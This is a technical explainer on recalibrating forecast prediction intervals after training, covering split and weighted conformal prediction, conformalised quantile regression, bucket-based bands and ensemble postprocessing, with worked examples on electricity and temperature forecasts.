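ProbRes had a lower CRPS than the bootstrap in all nine combinations of three forecasters and three data sets, and a smaller coverage gap in seven. The other two combinations were both for the shares, where the bootstrap's overall coverage was already close to 90%.

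ProbRes takes its residuals from the same data that trained the point forecaster, so its simulated spread can collapse too if a large network has memorised those data. Using residuals from held-out forecasts would avoid this. In its published form, the second stage also uses only past residuals, so it follows recent volatility rather than the level of the target. A forecaster can add the predicted mean as an input. If that is the only input and the model is a straight line, the second stage becomes the log regression that estimates γ.

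## Can prediction intervals be corrected after training?

A forecaster can correct prediction intervals after training by keeping the point forecasts and resetting the interval widths from errors on held-out data. This helps when a network has learned the wrong spread or when, as with many forecasts, the user cannot retrain the model. Conformal prediction is the best-known family of such methods. It works with any model and guarantees average coverage without assuming normal errors, but only some versions give the right width when the target's level is high.

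### One band from held-out errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out step by step. For a 90% interval, the forecaster

1. fits the model on one part of the data;
2. computes the absolute errors of its forecasts on the other part, which has n cases;
3. sorts these errors and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up;
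4. adds that error to every new forecast and subtracts it for the lower limit.

With 999 held-out hours, step 3 picks the 900th smallest error. The guarantee requires the new hour to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 hours is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 900 smallest with 90% probability, whatever the model or the error distribution.

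In the hourly example, where errors have a standard deviation of 5 in ordinary hours and 20 in peak hours, the 900th smallest error is about 10.1. Split conformal prediction therefore reproduces the constant band that covers 96% of ordinary hours and 39% of peak hours. Its coverage guarantee still holds because it applies only to the average over all hours.

### Dividing the errors by an estimated spread

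To make interval width vary with the level, the forecaster estimates a spread for every case, for instance from a variance function or a network's second output, then divides each held-out error by its estimated spread and sorts the results. The scaled error in position 0.9 × (n + 1) becomes a multiplier, and each new interval is the forecast plus or minus the multiplier times the estimated spread.

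If the estimated spreads of 5 in ordinary hours and 20 at peaks are correct, the multiplier is 1.645 and the bands are ±8.2 and ±32.9, which cover 90% of hours at both levels. If both estimates are half the true values, the multiplier doubles and the bands stay the same. If only the peak estimate is too low, at 10 instead of 20, the multiplier is 1.81 and the bands are ±9.0 and ±18.1. Overall coverage is still 90%, but it is 93% in ordinary hours and 63% at peaks. A single multiplier corrects the overall size of the spread but not how the spread changes with the level.

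Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) point out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that such mistakes are likely when the spread is estimated from the training errors of a network that has nearly memorised its data. Fitting the spread on held-out data, as Jordahn and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Romano and colleagues also added a constant to each estimated spread, which made the method more stable but brought the interval widths closer together.

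If the true spread is constant, letting it vary in the model only adds noise. In one simulated scenario in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025), intervals from a model with varying dispersion were 6% wider than those from a simpler model at 50 observations and 0.2% wider at 1,000.

### Correcting predicted quantiles

Romano and colleagues' own method, conformalised quantile regression (CQR), starts from a model that already predicts an interval. The forecaster

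1. trains a model with the pinball loss to predict the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles;
2. gives each held-out case a score, which is the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval or, as a negative number, its distance from the nearer limit if it fell inside;
3. takes the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1);
4. moves both limits outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

Romano and colleagues compared the three methods on 11 public data sets with 20 random splits each. With neural networks, the average width was 2.16 for the constant band, 1.81 for scaled errors and 1.40 for CQR, in units of the target's mean absolute value. All three covered about 90% of outcomes. The uncorrected quantile networks covered 88.5% with an average width of 1.49, although they had more training data. They did not report coverage by level of the target.

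Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) changes the width of every interval by the same amount, so the original quantiles must already capture how spread changes with the level. Suppose the predicted intervals are ±8.2 in ordinary hours, which is correct, and ±20 at peaks, which is too narrow. CQR widens both by about 0.6 on each side. Overall coverage rises to 90%, but peak coverage rises only from 68% to 70%.

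The correction can also adjust the upper and lower limits separately, which guarantees the share of misses on each side. A planner who stocks to the upper limit needs this version. In Romano and colleagues' tests, it raised the average interval width from 1.40 to 1.58.

For British day-ahead electricity prices, correcting the intervals after training fixed average coverage but little else. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* applied CQR with separate limits to a recurrent neural network, recomputing the corrections every day from the previous 60 days of errors. The test covered all 8,759 hours of 2025. Two alternatives were a quantile regression forest, which takes its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions, and a regression that combined the quantiles of three models.

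| Method | Coverage, all hours | Average width, £ per MWh | Coverage, prices above £200 | Pinball loss at the 0.95-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 12% | 1.39 |
| Neural network with CQR | 90.0% | 34.1 | 19% | – |
| Quantile regression forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 71% | 1.22 |
| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 32.8 | 65% | 1.15 |

Only 52 hours had prices above £200, and selecting hours by their outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look worse. The combination also has a lower pinball loss, which is calculated over every hour, and its intervals were hardly wider than the network's. The other models supplied information about when spikes were likely, which shifting all the limits by the same amount cannot do.

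### A separate band for each bucket of forecasts

The most direct way to get the intended coverage at each level is to run split conformal prediction separately for low, middle and high forecasts, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The forecaster fixes the bucket boundaries from the training data, sorts the held-out cases into buckets by forecast, and takes the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1) within each bucket. In the hourly example, this again gives bands of about ±8.2 and ±32.9, but without a model of the spread.

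*Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) compared the methods on five data sets, four of them about materials. Each test used gradient-boosted trees and 50 random splits. The table gives coverage for the quarter of cases with the highest forecasts, against a target of 90%.

| Target and number of cases | Constant band | Scaled errors | CQR | Four buckets |
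|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue strength, 437 | 73.5% | 85.8% | 79.7% | 92.5% |
| Concrete strength, 1,030 | 82.7% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| Electronic band gap, 4,604 | 77.7% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 90.4% |
| House prices, 20,640 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Superconductor temperature, 21,263 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The constant band covered about 90% of all cases in every data set. For house prices, the bucket method's widths rose from 0.83 in the lowest quarter to 2.18 in the highest, and their average was 4% below the constant band's width of 1.54. For superconductors, the bucket method's intervals were widest in the third quarter, where the constant band had its lowest coverage, 77.8%. Unlike a power law of the level, buckets can follow a spread that rises and then falls.

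However, the band is constant within each bucket. When Boruah checked coverage in eight groups instead of four, the bucket method's coverage fell short by more than chance would explain in most splits on three of the five data sets. In the superconductor data, the share of splits with a detectable shortfall rose from 24% with four groups to 100% with eight. The groups also have to reflect differences in spread. Boruah cites a 2026 study by Rafe and Das in which separate bands for small demographic groups worsened coverage for the worst-covered group.

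### How many cases a bucket needs

A 90% interval needs at least nine held-out cases per bucket. With nine, the new error is equally likely to have any of ten ranks, so it exceeds the largest held-out error 10% of the time. The method therefore uses that largest error as the interval's half-width. With eight, the new error would exceed the largest one about 11% of the time, so the method returns an infinite interval. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

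An interval calibrated on nine cases is valid, but its width varies widely between calibration sets. If peak errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20, the correct half-width for 90% coverage is 32.9. The calibrated half-width is the largest of the nine absolute errors, which falls below 24 about one time in ten and above 50 about one time in ten. The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a forecaster whose half-width is below 24 gets less than 78% coverage until the next recalibration.

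| Held-out cases in the bucket | Standard deviation of the actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9 points |
| 100 | 3 points |
| 900 | 1 point |

If one hour in ten is a peak, collecting 900 peak hours takes 9,000 hours of data, or about a year, and more data if the peaks come in runs.

On the fatigue data, the bucket intervals were 8% wider on average than the constant band. The 87 held-out cases gave about 22 per bucket, and in 41 of the 50 splits at least one bucket had so few cases that its largest error set the width of its band. When Boruah used the plain 90% quantile of each bucket's errors, without the adjustment for small samples, the intervals became 17% narrower than the constant band, but overall coverage fell to 86.5%.

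### What no method can guarantee

Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every exact combination of features only if its intervals have infinite expected width at almost every value of a continuous feature. This is because the held-out data almost never contain a case with exactly the same features as the new one, and outcomes at that point could differ from those nearby.

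Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 90% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A 99% interval meets it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 10% of that group's cases. In the hourly example, a constant 99% band has a half-width of 32.9, so every ordinary hour would get a band suited to a peak. They prove that no method can meet this requirement with intervals essentially shorter than those obtained by raising overall coverage in this way.

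Intervals can be corrected to reach their target coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as ranges of the forecast. *pintervals* (2026), which describes software for conformal intervals, states that this coverage is guaranteed for any division into separate groups, and that the number of held-out cases per group is the limiting factor. Under assumptions such as smoothly changing outcomes, a method can also approach the target coverage at every input as the data grow, but the forecaster cannot verify this from a limited sample.

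A valid interval may still be useless for rare events. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, applied conformal prediction to 678,013 motor insurance policies, more than 95% of which had no claims. Every 95% prediction set was either empty or contained a single value. To assess the chance of a claim, an insurer needs a predicted probability or a much higher coverage level.

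### When the future differs from the past

Time series are rarely exchangeable. The mix of levels can change even if the noise at each level does not. For example, a forecaster might calibrate in summer, when 2% of hours are peaks, and forecast in winter, when 30% are. The constant band is ±8.5 and covers only 74% of winter hours. Separate bands of ±8.2 for off-peak hours and ±32.9 for peak hours would still cover 90%, so letting width follow the level also protects against this kind of drift. However, 2% of a summer's hours may be too few to estimate the peak band well.

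The relation between level and spread can also change. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2% of outcomes in their original order and 89.9% after random shuffling, which makes the data exchangeable. The shortfall occurred mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

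Their remedy gives an error from i steps ago a weight of 0.99ⁱ, so that recent errors count most. This raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals 7% wider. Weighting recent data in the same way when fitting the model gave 89.3% coverage, with intervals 7% narrower than the original. They also prove that if the data changed abruptly k steps ago and have been stable since, coverage falls short by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

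Weighting makes the shortage of peaks worse. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage becomes unstable when the effective sample size is small. With weights of 0.99ⁱ, the effective sample size is about 200 however long the history is. If one hour in ten is a peak, the effective number of peaks is about 20.

Adaptive conformal inference, which *conformalForecast* (2026) credits to Gibbs and Candès (2021), adjusts the miss rate used to set the next interval after each outcome. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers that rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. This keeps the long-run share of misses near 10%, even if the data drift. But the intervals widen only after a miss, so they are still too narrow on the first evening of a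 cold spell and may still be too wide when calm weather returns, and these two errors can cancel in the average miss rate.

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods of this type on 2,000 half-hours of electricity demand in New South Wales. They covered 93% to 95% of outcomes. Five had average widths between 0.51 and 0.56. The sixth, DtACI, had a median width of 0.53 but an infinite average, because its interval becomes infinite when its target miss rate falls to zero. The longest run of misses ranged from one to seven. Long runs matter to a grid operator because they are most likely during a sustained peak.

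A forecaster can avoid the delay by giving more weight to past errors made under conditions similar to the present ones. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) did this for renewable power with an 80% coverage target. Coverage was close to 80% at every hour, slightly higher in peak hours and slightly lower otherwise. The method widened intervals in the mornings and evenings and often narrowed them at midday, when the original intervals were wide. CQR widened the intervals by nearly the same amount at every hour. Because the paper compared coverage by hour and not by forecast, it is only indirect evidence about coverage by level.

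### Spread from an ensemble of simulations

Weather forecasters have another source of information about the spread, because the members of an ensemble tend to disagree more when the weather is harder to predict. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) turns this disagreement into a normal predictive distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean,

variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

The coefficients come from recent forecasts and outcomes, typically from the last 20 to 40 days. With c = 0.5 and d = 1.5, an ensemble with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C gives a forecast spread of 0.9 °C, and one with a standard deviation of 2 °C gives 2.5 °C. If the ensemble's standard deviation were uninformative, d would be near zero and the forecast spread nearly constant.

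The spread here follows the weather situation instead of the level. This can be an advantage for wind power. In the earlier turbine example, running each simulated wind speed through the power curve would show the risk of a shutdown at 24 m/s.

Möller and Groß (2019), in *Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model*, compared EMOS with a method that first corrects each ensemble member using its own recent errors. They used a 50-member European ensemble at 76 German stations between 2002 and 2014. The second method's spread is a weighted average of two standard deviations, one from the members' past errors and one from the disagreement among the corrected members.

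| Horizon | CRPS, EMOS | CRPS, with error history |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.906 | 0.903 |
| 48 hours | 1.010 | 0.990 |
| 72 hours | 1.124 | 1.095 |

The gain was 0.3% at 24 hours and 2.6% at 72 hours. EMOS intervals were still too narrow at all three horizons, with U-shaped PIT histograms, and the error history corrected much of this, but not all. The comparison did not include a constant-variance version, so it does not measure how much the ensemble's disagreement contributed. It also does not report calibration by temperature. The normal distribution can also fail in the tail. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, a similar correction overestimated the probability of heat records.

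### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal band | Some hundreds of held-out cases at any level | All differences between levels |
| Scaled errors | The same, and an estimate of the spread | A wrong ratio between the spread at low and high levels |
| CQR | The same, and a model of the quantiles | Quantiles that are too narrow only at peaks |
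| Buckets by forecast | At least 9 cases per bucket, and hundreds for stable coverage | Changes of spread inside a bucket |
| Weighted or adaptive versions | A steady supply of recent outcomes | The first peaks after a calm period |
| EMOS | An ensemble and about a month of outcomes | Risks that the ensemble misses, and a wrong shape in the tail |

Like the constant band and CQR, isotonic recalibration makes one correction for all levels.

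A forecaster with few peaks usually has to choose between scaled errors and buckets. Suppose 20 of 200 held-out hours are peaks. With buckets, the actual coverage at peaks varies by about 6 points from one held-out sample to another. With scaled errors and a correct ratio between the peak and ordinary spreads, it varies by about 2 points, because all 200 hours determine the one multiplier. But if the estimated peak spread is half the true value, peak coverage is about 63%, and more ordinary hours will not improve it. With 20 peaks, scaled errors are the better starting point, and counting the misses among those peaks can reveal an error that large. With several hundred peaks, the forecaster can give them their own bucket and still use scaled errors within it, so that the band varies inside the bucket.
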